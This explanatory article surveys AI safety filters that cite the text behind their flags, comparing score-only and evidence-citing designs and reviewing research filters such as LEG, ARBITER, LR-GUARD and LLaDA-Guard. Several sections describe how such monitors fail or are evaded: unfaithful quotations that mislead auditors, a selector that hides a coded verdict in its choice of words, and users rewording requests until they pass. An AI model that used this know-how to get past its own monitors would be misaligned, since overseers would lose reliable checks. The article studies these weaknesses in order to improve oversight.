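# Requiring AI safety filters to cite the text behind their flags

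## What a safety filter reports, and what citing evidence adds

A safety filter is a model or program that checks the messages passing to and from an AI system against a set of rules and flags any that break them. Developers also call it a guardrail, a guard model or a monitor. It usually runs alongside the chatbot or agent it protects and is used only to judge text. The rules typically cover threats, weapons, self-harm, malware and the exposure of personal data, though what counts as a violation varies by company.

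Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) observe in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that most filters return a label without an explanation. Some newer filters also quote the text that is supposed to justify the flag. The case for requiring such a quotation rests on three claims: it makes the filter more accurate, it makes errors easier for an inspector to find, and it gives the person flagged something to respond to. One of these claims could hold for a given filter even if the others don't.

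### Where filters sit and what follows a flag

An input filter reads the user's request before the main model answers, and an output filter reads the answer. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives reasons for running both. Stopping a bad request early saves the cost of running the main model, while the output filter catches harmful answers to requests that looked harmless. The output filter can delay the answer, because the system may have to hold text back until the filter has read it.

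Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can break a rule even if the final answer does not. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a user who asked how to hide mace from airport security. The model refused in its final answer, but its reasoning had already described ways to conceal the spray. They tested 18 filters on prompts, reasoning traces and final answers, and 14 did best on prompts, next best on answers and worst on traces.

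Systems respond to flags in different ways. In the most common arrangement, which *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls "hard gating", the system replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. The paper proposes a softer approach, in which the filter adds its warning to the request before the main model answers. Anthropic often sends the request to another model instead. When a biology filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). For developers who use the automatic version of this handover, later turns of the same conversation go straight to the substitute model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

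A flag can also affect a user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read a flagged ChatGPT conversation in context and then dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. So a mistaken flag may lead to a slightly worse answer, or it may start a process that ends with the user losing their account. Human reviewers are the main protection against that second outcome.

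### What comes back with the flag

The example from here on is this user request: "Write a text to my ex saying I know where she parks and she will regret leaving".

The simplest thing a filter can report is a number. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free service that scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment of any target, and adds a yes-or-no flag. Amazon's Bedrock service also returns a severity score per category, and according to AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, the customer picks the threshold that counts as a violation. The meaning of a score can change over time, and OpenAI warns that customers who built rules on particular scores may have to recalibrate them because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

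Other filters name the rule but give no number. Meta's Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes from a list of 14 hazards, such as S1 for violent crimes. Mozilla.ai, which publishes software for running many filters through one interface, documents this format on its *Llama Guard* page. Anthropic's filters return a policy area and a stock sentence, such as one saying the request "could enable cyber harm". Sometimes both fields are empty because the refusal matches no named category.

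A free-text explanation can show why an innocent-looking sentence amounts to a threat, which a number can't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy from the customer, reasons about the text in prose and then gives a verdict, according to Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page. According to the page on *Nemotron Content Safety*, Nvidia's equivalent gives separate verdicts on the request and the response, and the user can also turn on its reasoning. But nothing ensures that an explanation matches the text, or even the verdict. Huang and colleagues found that when they rewarded their filter during training for using the expected keywords, it could score well by labelling a request harmful and then arguing that the request was harmless.

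Evidence-citing filters return the offending words. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a small filter called LEG that labels a prompt and marks the words behind the label. Islam and colleagues followed it with ARBITER, a larger model that writes arguments for a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt, then returns a label and a list of phrases. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces ARBITER's successor, which produces the same kind of list without writing out the arguments. All three are research systems. Mozilla.ai's common output format, described under *Types*, already has a field for marked passages, but Llama Guard and the Nvidia filter leave it empty.

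For the running example, a score-only filter and an evidence-citing filter might return the following (both outputs are invented).

| | Score-only filter | Evidence-citing filter |
|---|---|---|
| Label | harassment | harassment |
| Score | 0.93 | none |
| Rule | none | no harassing language towards any target |
| Quote | none | "I know where she parks and she will regret leaving" |
| Position | none | characters 30 to 79 |

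A program can check part of the right-hand column, namely whether those 50 characters appear at that place in the request, which it could not do for a free-text explanation. Wu and colleagues apply this check when they build their test set. They keep a piece of evidence only if it is an unbroken stretch of the source text, and they send the item to human annotators if no usable quotation is left.

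The example also shows a limit of quotation. "I know where she parks" is harmless by itself, and "she will regret leaving" might be a remark about a job. They become threatening when combined and sent to a former partner, but the quote leaves out the words that identify her as one. OpenAI makes a related point about long conversations, where each message can seem harmless and only the pattern is worrying. A filter that must quote a passage has no good one to quote in such a case.

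### Accuracy and how to measure it

The accuracy claim is that a filter required to cite evidence makes fewer mistakes than a comparable filter that is not. This might be true because a filter that has learned which words make a text harmful in context should be less likely to flag harmless ones. Islam and Surdeanu, for example, contrast "How to kill someone?" with "How to kill a computer process?". But a filter that looks for a quotable passage may miss harm that is spread across a text.

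The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through. Mozilla.ai measured false positive rates on two collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. On XSTest, Llama Guard flagged 2.8% of the harmless prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard 10% and the Nvidia filter 26%. On OR-Bench, the rates were 12.6%, 43.9% and 67.4%. The three filters differ in size, training and rules, so these figures don't show that free-text reasoning makes filters flag more harmless texts. They do show that a filter's false positive rate depends on the texts used to test it, so the rate means little unless those texts are identified.

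Precision is the share of flagged texts that do break the rule, and it depends heavily on how rare violations are. ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, is about 7% toxic by Artificial Analysis' count. On 10,000 such prompts, 700 of them toxic, a filter that catches 90% of the toxic ones and has a 10% false positive rate would flag 630 correctly and 930 wrongly, for a precision of about 40%. If only 10 of the 10,000 were toxic, which is closer to what people who review flags for a living face, the same filter would flag 9 correctly and 999 wrongly, for a precision below 1%.

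Companies often publish figures that are neither of these. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company loosened the safeguards after developers complained about the interruptions. Its August update cut biology-related reroutings by about 85%. Both figures count correct and mistaken flags together, so a filter could achieve the same cut by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use biology, but it gives no rate.

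In an out-of-domain test, researchers try a filter on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Islam and Surdeanu report their largest model's F1, a score that combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught, here on a scale of 0 to 100. On the same ToxicChat test prompts, the model scored 78.6 after training on ToxicChat, 70.0 after training on a dataset called AEGIS2.0, and 61.7 after training on a third, WildGuardMix. A filter in service constantly receives texts unlike its training data, so the lower scores are a better guide to how it will perform.

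The most telling experiment would compare two filters with the same base model and the same training texts, only one of which learns to cite. The claim gains support if the citing filter flags fewer harmless texts, catches as many harmful ones, and keeps this advantage on unfamiliar kinds of text. It loses support if the two filters perform alike, if the advantage disappears on unfamiliar texts, or if the citing filter flags fewer harmless texts but misses threats that no single phrase contains.

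### Auditing, and the quotation that convinces for the wrong reason

Quotations could help an auditor find individual wrong flags and notice when many of them share a cause. If a filter flags the question about the computer process and quotes "kill", the auditor can see the error immediately. Given only a score of 0.93, the auditor has to go back to the whole text. The auditor can also sort thousands of flags by quoted words and find that one verb accounts for a large share of the complaints from programmers. Islam and Surdeanu make a similar argument for the design, saying that reviewers and auditors may need the rationale for a block to check it against policy or law. Their classification and masking tests measure how well the filter performs but don't measure how well auditors perform when using it.

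To test whether quotations help reviewers, one would give them a mix of right and wrong flags, some with quotations and some without. The claim gains support if reviewers who see the quotations catch more of the wrong flags, or catch as many in less time. It fails if they approve more wrong flags because a quotation looks like proof. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a system's output even though it is wrong.

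A quotation can also be convincing without being the reason for the flag. Plausibility is how well the cited words match what a human annotator would mark, and faithfulness is how much the filter's decision depended on them. Suppose a filter learned from data in which almost every message about an ex was harassment, and now flags any request that contains the word "ex". Given the running example, it quotes "she will regret leaving". The quotation is plausible, because most annotators would mark those words too. But it is unfaithful, because the decision depended on the word "ex", and the filter would also flag "Write a text to my ex saying happy birthday".

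An auditor who read a hundred flags like the first would find no problem, because each flag is correct and each quotation is relevant. Checking that the quoted words appear in the text would not help either, since they do. The auditor would have to test the filter, for instance by deleting the quoted words and seeing whether its confidence falls. If the filter had quoted "my ex" instead, the citation would have looked like a poor reason for the flag but been far more useful, because it would have exposed the fault. Islam and colleagues raise the same worry about written-out reasoning, citing earlier research which found that such reasoning can look sensible to people without reflecting the basis of a model's decision.

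Searching for patterns depends most on faithfulness. If the quotations are unfaithful, tallying them shows how the filter presents its flags but may show little about what triggers them.

### Answering a flag

The last claim is that citing evidence helps the person whose text was flagged to respond. If the filter reports only "harassment, 0.93", the writer in the running example can do little but deny the charge. Quoting the flagged words lets the writer explain that they are dialogue for a screenplay, or see how they read and withdraw them.

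One of Anthropic's filters flags requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic advises developers who trigger it to check their system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) and any skills and tool descriptions they have attached, because the wording at fault can be in any of them. If the filter quoted that wording, developers wouldn't have to search for it.

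Evidence for this claim would come from appeals. If showing people the quotation, rather than only a category, leads to more reversals for those wrongly flagged but not for those rightly flagged, then it helps correct errors. If reversals rise equally in both groups, it only helps people argue better. If reversals don't change, it doesn't help with appeals. Even if appeals improved, it would count against the requirement if people with harmful aims used the quotation to reword requests until they passed.

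Some flags would stand no matter how a user responded to the cited evidence. Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin in its biology filter, blocking some requests that it considers very likely benign. A student whose question falls inside the margin has no ground for appeal even if every quoted word is innocent, because the rule covers innocent questions of that sort. Faithfulness matters here too, though its importance varies more than it does for audits. A human reviewer who judges the request afresh can work from a plausible quotation, even an unfaithful one. A user who rewrites the quoted words and tries again needs a faithful quotation, because if the filter was actually reacting to "ex", the new version will fail as well.

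## How a filter finds the passage it cites

A user who rewrites the quoted words and tries again relies on a link between the quotation and the verdict. The strength of that link depends on the filter's design. A filter may compute its verdict first and then search for the words that led to it, or it may compute the verdict from the quoted words alone. Most recent designs fall between the two. Several of the methods come from research on film and beer reviews, where the quoted words are called an extractive rationale.

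### Scoring the words of a finished filter

A developer who already has a score-only filter can use an attribution method without changing the filter. The method runs the filter on altered copies of a request and uses the changes in score to work out how much each word contributed. Islam and Surdeanu applied two widely used attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, to a safety classifier with no built-in explanation mechanism.

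LIME ran the classifier on 1,500 copies of each request, each with a random set of words removed, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" for each copy. LIME then fits a much simpler model to those results, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original request. The simple model gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words present. A large positive weight means that the classifier's probability of "unsafe" tended to be higher when the word was there.

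SHAP also hides words, but it picks the combinations to estimate each word's Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a filter scores the running example at 0.9, and at 0.1 when both "ex" and "regret" are missing. With only "ex" restored the score is 0.2, and with only "regret" restored it is 0.3. Adding "ex" first raises the score by 0.1 and adding it second raises it by 0.6, so its value is the average, 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.45 for "regret", and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.8.

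Turning these scores into a quotation still requires a cut-off. Islam and Surdeanu chose the one that best reproduced the word labels in their development data. The ranking of the words therefore reflects the classifier's behaviour, but the length of the quotation depends on what was labelled unsafe in that data.

Both methods measure how the classifier responds, which is some reason to think the citation is faithful. But they measure its responses to texts with words removed, and a classifier that wasn't trained on such texts may respond to them erratically. LIME's additive model also can't represent two phrases that are threatening only in combination. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that many attribution methods give reasonable-looking explanations even for random networks.

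Attribution explains a verdict after the classifier has reached it, so it leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, as Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) note in *UNIREX*. It therefore can't provide the gain in accuracy offered as a reason for citing evidence. It could only help with audits and appeals, and it requires more computation, because methods that hide words typically need at least one extra run of the classifier for every word.

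### Letting the classifier see only the quotation

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed a design that ties the prediction much more closely to the selected text. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks out some of its words. A second network, the classifier, makes the prediction from those words alone. They trained the pair on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and other qualities, without giving the selector any labels for which words mattered.

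Training adjusts both networks to reduce a penalty, or loss. For a single rating, the loss on one review is:

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The first term forces the selection to contain enough information for the prediction. The other two penalise selections that are long or broken up. In the running example, quoting the last ten words incurs a penalty of 10λ₁ + λ₂, because the selection switches on once and stays on to the end. Selecting "ex", "parks" and "regret" incurs 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. If the two weights are equal, the scattered words have the lower penalty, at 9 against 11. If a switch is penalised twice as much as a word, the phrase has the lower penalty, at 12 against 15. The developer's choice of weights therefore strongly affects whether users see phrases or keywords.

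The selector either picks a word or doesn't, so the usual way of improving a network, by making small changes to its outputs, doesn't apply directly. Lei and colleagues had the selector produce several random selections for each review, computed the loss of each and made those with lower loss more likely. When the trained system predicted the rating for appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance.

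This design ties the citation to the decision more strongly than any of the others. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the design's distinctive property "certification of exclusion", meaning that a word outside the selection is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. If a harassment filter of this kind passed only "she will regret leaving" to its classifier, the word "ex" could not have affected the decision, because the classifier never received it.

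The selector, however, has access to the whole text, which creates a loophole. Zheng and colleagues describe a selector that contains a complete classifier. It classifies the text, then selects the first word if the result is positive or the first two words if it is negative. The second network only has to count the words. Such a system would be as accurate as an ordinary classifier, and every prediction would depend entirely on the selected words, but those words would not explain the prediction. This scheme is easy to spot, but it would be much harder to spot if the selector chose the three most negative words in the text whenever its own result was negative.

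*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an example in which the selector labels a text negative because it contains "Iran", then passes on the word "disappointed". The faulty harassment filter described earlier could work the same way, with a selector that reacts to "ex" and passes on "she will regret leaving". The certificate would be valid for the classifier but would hide the fault in the selector.

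*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) proposes a partial remedy. It adds an adversary, a third network that tries to predict the answer from the words the selector leaves out, and trains the selector to leave out nothing that would help the adversary. A selector that relied on "ex" would then have to include "ex". Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector could select all the relevant words and still add its coded signal, and that the longer selection would make the signal harder to notice.

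They also tested how predictable real selectors are. They trained two systems on sentences from film reviews, then replaced single words with near-synonyms and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection changed in 34% of these cases for one system and 23% for the other. In the more accurate system, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the sentences before and after a replacement, and got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing. These results suggest that people would have trouble noticing if selectors were passing coded verdicts, though they don't prove that these selectors were doing so.

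Practical problems have also limited the design. The classifier can adapt to whatever the selector happens to pick, which makes those picks look right and locks both networks into a bad solution. According to *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), most such systems use older, simpler networks, and the selections get worse with pre-trained language models. Chan and colleagues add that accuracy usually suffers because the classifier doesn't see the rest of the text. This could be a serious problem for a safety filter, since "she will regret leaving" is hard to judge without knowing who will receive it. In LEG, ARBITER and the newer filters described below, the part that decides reads the whole request.

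### Labelling the request and its words together

LEG processes a request once to classify both the whole request and each word in it. A pre-trained network called an encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Two small classifiers, called heads, take these lists as input. The request head labels the whole request "safe" or "unsafe" from a weighted average of all the lists. The word head labels each token "safe" or "unsafe" from that token's list alone, and LEG cites the unsafe words as evidence.

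The request head never receives the word head's output, so a developer could delete the word head after training without changing any verdict. The citation and the decision are connected through the encoder, which has to serve both heads.

Islam and Surdeanu train the whole network with a joint loss:

loss = R / (2σ₁²) + W / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

R is the penalty for mislabelling the request, and W is the average penalty for mislabelling its tokens. Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the other parameters. Raising σ₁ reduces the weight on R but also raises log σ₁, so training can't avoid the penalties just by reducing the weight on both tasks.

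R and W both start from cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as p, the probability given to the correct label, shrinks. LEG multiplies it by 1 + δ(1 − p)^γ, where γ controls how quickly the extra penalty fades as p rises. For a token, δ measures how one-sided its use is in the training data. If "kill" appeared 90 times in unsafe contexts and 10 times in safe ones, δ would be (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. With γ set to 2, the penalty would be about 1.5 times the normal one if the network gave the correct label "unsafe" a probability of 0.2, and almost exactly the normal one at a probability of 0.95. For a whole request, LEG computes δ from the tokens whose labels match the request's label.

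When a word's label goes against its usual pattern, as with "kill" in "How to kill a computer process?", δ is zero and a mistake gets only the normal penalty. Islam and Surdeanu argue that the network still learns such exceptions, because the adjustment changes the size of the penalty and not the label. But the adjustment makes the penalty larger for mistakes on typical uses than on exceptions, which are where filters tend to flag harmless text.

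The existing datasets recorded only whether each request was safe, so Islam and Surdeanu got the word labels from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. They asked it why a request was considered safe and which words showed this, then asked the same question with "unsafe" in place of "safe". One of the two questions always has a false premise, which language models tend to accept. Islam and Surdeanu therefore kept word labels only when the model gave the correct verdict both times, and only for words that appeared in both answers.

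The worked example is the request "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". When asked why this was safe, GPT-4o-mini labeled it unsafe and listed "hack into" and "steal personal data". When asked why it was unsafe, the model again labeled it unsafe and listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The method then labeled the overlap between the two lists, "hack" and "steal personal data", as unsafe and every other word as safe.

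The procedure produced word labels for about two thirds of the requests in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix and 86% of those in ToxicChat. On the remaining requests, LEG learns only the overall verdict. Passing the test shows that GPT-4o-mini keeps its verdict when asked a leading question, which is a reasonable sign that it understood the request. But the test probably removes many ambiguous requests, for which good evidence would be most useful. A human annotator who independently marked a sample agreed moderately with the labels, and most differences were about where a phrase should begin or end.

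These labels can make LEG's citations plausible but not faithful. GPT-4o-mini chose the words before LEG was trained, so the labels can't be based on which words LEG relies on. The joint loss doesn't compare the two heads either. LEG could in principle label the running example unsafe because of "ex" while its word head marked "regret" and "leaving", and the loss would be low as long as both outputs matched the labels.

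Chan and colleagues' system ties the words it picks directly to the classifier's decision. During training, it deletes the top-scoring words and runs the classifier again, then runs it on those words alone. The loss falls if the classifier's confidence drops when the words are deleted and holds up when only they remain. Researchers call the first quantity comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency. LEG omits this step and relies on the shared encoder. Chan and colleagues think sharing an encoder can improve faithfulness, because the part that picks the words then has more access to what the classifier uses. Deletion tests could check whether it does so in LEG.

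### Writing out the arguments, then quoting

ARBITER is a text-generating model that writes both its verdict and its quotation. Islam and colleagues built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. ARBITER first writes the case for a safe verdict, then the case for an unsafe one, then compares the two and picks the stronger. It then writes the label and the quoted phrases in a short record in JSON, a standard data format.

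In the running example, the safe case might be that the user is upset and wants help with a blunt message. The unsafe case might be that the message threatens a former partner and tells her that someone is tracking her. If the unsafe case came out stronger, the record would hold the label "unsafe" and a list of phrases such as "I know where she parks" and "she will regret leaving". This output is also invented. Unlike LEG, ARBITER can use the fact that the message goes to an ex when it explains the threat.

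The base model generated its own training material for the arguments. It wrote the safe and unsafe cases separately, without being given the correct label, and then compared them. Islam and colleagues shuffled the order of the two cases so that the comparison would not favour whichever came last. They took the phrases for the final record from the LEG word labels. ARBITER therefore needs no larger teacher model for its arguments, but it still relies on GPT-4o-mini for what counts as good evidence.

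Ordinary fine-tuning averages the penalty over every token in the output. This works poorly for ARBITER because the label is a single word, while the arguments and the comparison can run to 88 tokens and would have up to 88 times as much influence on training. Islam and colleagues instead average the penalty within each part of the output and add these averages using fixed weights.

| Part of the loss | Weight |
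|---|---|
| Final label | 1.0 |
| Quoted phrases | 1.0 |
| Winner | 0.5 |
| Alignment between parts | 0.2 |
| Arguments and comparison | 0.1 |
| JSON punctuation and field names | 0.1 |

The label now has ten times the weight of all the arguments together, however long they are, and the quoted phrases count as much as the label. Islam and colleagues chose the weights by intuition. Varying the weights one at a time barely changed the results, which suggests that the separate averaging matters more than the exact weights.

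The alignment term uses the network's internal representations. It falls when the representation of the comparison is closer to the case that matches the correct label than to the other case. For unsafe requests, it also falls when the comparison and the quoted phrases have similar representations. It is the only term that links the reasoning to the quotation, but two passages can have similar representations without either having influenced the verdict.

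The order in which the filter writes its label and evidence also matters. A model of this kind writes from left to right, so each word can depend only on what comes before it. ARBITER writes the label before the phrases, so the list of phrases can't have produced the label. Both depend on the request and the arguments, and the phrases also depend on the label. ARBITER could therefore choose "unsafe" for one reason and then quote whatever best fits that label. Researchers disagree about which order is better. Zheng and colleagues want the evidence to come before the prediction, but they report that the opposite order is preferred in the work with the "Iran" example.

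The final label doesn't have to follow from the written arguments either. Two annotators read ARBITER's output for 200 requests and judged that the comparison agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. In the rest, the comparison would have misled a reader who took it as the reason for the label.

### Reasoning in hidden tokens

Writing the arguments takes time, so ARBITER's successor, LR-GUARD, skips them unless someone asks for them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes how LR-GUARD replaces them with 32 special tokens that don't represent words. Eight replace the safe case, eight the unsafe case and sixteen the comparison. The model processes all 32 together with the request in one pass, then writes the winner, the label and the quoted phrases as ARBITER does. It is about 19 times faster than ARBITER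 when handling requests one at a time.

LR-GUARD consists of a fixed language model and two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change its behaviour. The guard adapter produces the verdict and the phrases. The reconstruction adapter turns the hidden tokens back into readable arguments. The joint loss has three parts:

loss = imitation of ARBITER + correctness of the verdict and phrases + accuracy of the reconstruction

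In the imitation part, LR-GUARD learns to make its hidden tokens resemble ARBITER's internal representations of the matching arguments, and to match the probabilities ARBITER gives to "safe" and "unsafe". When ARBITER gets a training request wrong, the training ignores ARBITER's probabilities and comparison, and gives ARBITER's two cases a quarter of their normal weight. The reconstruction part trains the second adapter to reproduce ARBITER's text. It also changes the hidden tokens so that they keep the information needed to write out the arguments.

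To check whether the hidden tokens affect the verdict, the developers replaced their contents with those from another request of similar length. The model's confidence in the correct answer generally fell when the other request had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label. The hidden tokens therefore carry information that affects the verdict, and this test is better evidence of their causal role than anything in LR-GUARD's loss.

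The evidence doesn't cover the reconstructed text. LR-GUARD generates this text after the decision and never feeds it back into the decision, and the training target is what ARBITER wrote about the request. A fluent reconstruction may therefore describe ARBITER's reasoning better than LR-GUARD's own. An annotator compared 100 reconstructions with the ARBITER originals and found that all three parts kept their meaning in 72 of them. The reconstructed comparison agreed with LR-GUARD's final label in 85 of the 100.

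LR-GUARD outputs the quoted phrases separately with every unsafe verdict, whether or not anyone requests a reconstruction. They relate to the verdict in the same way as ARBITER's do. An auditor who wants to know what triggered a flag gains little from the hidden reasoning unless a deletion test supports the phrases.

### Masking one word at a time

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, introduced, returns to measuring the effect of each word, but with an unusual classifier. Its base is a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. To judge a request, it hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them when told that the request is unsafe. It repeats this with the label "safe" and compares the results:

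s = log p(request, given "unsafe") − log p(request, given "safe")

If the score s is above zero, the label "unsafe" explains the text better and the filter flags it. By default, LLaDA-Guard averages over three random sets of hidden words for each label, hiding 15% of the words each time. One part of its training loss rewards a score on the correct side of zero. Another rewards reconstructing the hidden words well under the correct label, because otherwise the model could get the comparison right while modelling the text badly under both labels.

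To find the responsible words, Lek and colleagues mask each token in turn, recompute s and record how far it falls. They then rank the tokens by the fall. They contrast this with ranking words by attention, which measures how much a network draws on each word when producing its verdict, but not how much each word changes the score. Masking requires considerable extra computation. At the default setting, each score takes six reconstructions, so the 17 words of the running example would need 102 more, assuming one token per word.

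LLaDA-Guard's method measures what the decision depends on more directly than the other methods current filters use, because it ranks words by their effect on the score that produces the flag. It can still miss evidence when a request contains more than one sufficient reason for the flag. If "I know where she parks" and "she will regret leaving" were each enough to keep the score high, masking any one word would hardly change it, and every word would look unimportant. SHAP works better in such cases because it also tests each word while others are missing. Both methods produce a ranking, so someone has to decide where the quotation starts and stops.

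Lek and colleagues suggest using the ranking when a user disputes a refusal. Their example is a request to "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world". The system masks the highest-ranked words and fills the gaps under the label "safe", which turns the request into one about ways "to understand the concept of the universe". The user learns which words were the problem, but the suggested replacement asks about something else.

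### Checking that the quotation exists

LEG, LLaDA-Guard, LIME, SHAP and the selectors mark words already in the request, so they can't misquote it. ARBITER and LR-GUARD write out the phrases they cite, so they could get them wrong. Their instructions and training examples call for exact copying, but neither guarantees it. ARBITER's software forces its final record to follow the JSON format, but a misquoted phrase can still fit that format.

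A program can catch these errors by searching the request for an exact match to each quoted phrase. If it finds no match, it rejects the quotation, and the operator can run the filter again or send the flag to a person. In the running example, "I know where she parks" would pass, but "I know where you park" would fail. "She parks, she will regret leaving" would also fail, because it joins two separate passages.

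The program has to skip safe verdicts, because ARBITER fills their evidence field with the words "safe prompt". Its designer must decide whether differences in capitalization, line breaks or apostrophe shape count as errors. "She" appears twice in the running example, so a filter that quoted only that word would also have to give its position.

Checking that a quotation appears in the request is worthwhile, because a quotation that fails is not evidence from the request. But passing the check proves very little. A harassment flag that quoted "Write a text" would pass, although those words break no rule. Judging whether the quoted words support the flag requires reading them against the rule and the rest of the request. The check also can't show whether the quoted words caused the verdict. A selector that signaled its verdict by quoting either the first word or the first two words of the request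 would pass every time.

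## Training experiments: does learning to cite evidence improve accuracy?

LEG's verdicts don't use the output of its word head, so learning to cite can make LEG more accurate only by improving the encoder that both heads share during training. An encoder trained to mark "kill" as unsafe in one request and safe in another may learn to represent context better, which would also help the head that labels the whole request.

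### The same encoder with and without word labels

Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG with a label-only version they call the Prompt Baseline, which has the same pre-trained encoder and learns from the same requests but receives no word labels. They trained both versions at two sizes, a base model with 86 million parameters and a large one with 304 million, separately on AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. They then tested every model on all three datasets and averaged each score over three training runs with different random seeds.

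These are the F1 scores of the large models trained on AEGIS2.0:

| Test set | Label-only | LEG |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 (in domain) | 87.37 | 87.54 |
| WildGuardMix | 76.71 | 79.04 |
| ToxicChat | 61.24 | 69.98 |

The two versions perform equally well on the kind of text they trained on, but LEG does better on unfamiliar text. The gap on ToxicChat would matter in practice. If both filters caught 85% of the 700 toxic requests in a sample of 10,000, their scores would correspond to about 650 wrong flags for the label-only version and about 405 for LEG.

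The next table gives LEG's gain or loss in F1 points for all 18 comparisons.

| Trained on | Tested on | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 (in domain) | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | +10.5 | +8.7 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix (in domain) | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | −2.6 | +2.4 |
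| ToxicChat | ToxicChat (in domain) | −7.9 | +4.1 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | +5.8 | +2.2 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | +1.6 | +1.2 |

LEG wins 11 of the 12 out-of-domain comparisons but only 3 of the 6 in-domain ones, where the large model always gains and the base model always loses. The out-of-domain result is less firm than that count suggests, because in six of the wins the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two scores across the three runs. None of the other five wins comes from a model trained on WildGuardMix. The 12 comparisons also aren't independent, since each trained model supplies two of them.

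The base model's worst result was on ToxicChat, where it scored 68.67 after training on that dataset, compared with 76.57 for the label-only version. It caught 89.5% of the toxic requests, but only 54% of its flags were correct. A filter flags a request when the probability it assigns to "unsafe" passes a cut-off, and Islam and Surdeanu left the cut-off at its default for every model. When they chose a better one using separate development data, LEG's score rose to 75, which suggests the loss was largely due to the default cut-off.

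The same could be true of some of the gains. LEG may get a higher F1 on an unfamiliar dataset because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones better, or only because the default cut-off happens to suit it better on that dataset. Comparing the two versions across a range of cut-offs would show which explanation is right.

Islam and Surdeanu also tested LEG on unfamiliar topics by removing four topics from the WildGuardMix training data. Its F1 barely changed on fraud, violence and disinformation, but fell from 87.3 to 62.2 on copyright violations. They didn't repeat this test with the label-only version, so it doesn't show whether the word labels help LEG handle new topics.

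### What else differs between the two versions

LEG differs from the Prompt Baseline in its word labels and in its loss, which includes the extra penalty for mistakes on typical uses of words. Islam and Surdeanu retrained LEG without the penalty, keeping the word labels and ordinary cross-entropy. This version beat the Prompt Baseline's averages in only 6 of the 12 out-of-domain comparisons, compared with 9 of 12 for the full LEG in the matching set of runs. The average gain was 1.7 points without the penalty and 2.9 with it.

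These are single runs compared with three-run averages, so the counts are rough. Still, the large gains on ToxicChat after training on AEGIS2.0 remain, at 10.5 points for the base model and 7.2 for the large one. The word labels seem enough to produce the largest gains, while LEG's wins in nearly every comparison depend partly on the special loss.

A harder problem is that the word labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a much larger model. LEG therefore learned from GPT-4o-mini's output as well as the dataset's own labels, while the Prompt Baseline learned only from the dataset's labels. Some of the gain may come from this extra training signal rather than from learning to locate evidence. One could test this by also training the Prompt Baseline on something else from GPT-4o-mini, such as the type of harm in each request, and seeing whether it catches up with LEG.

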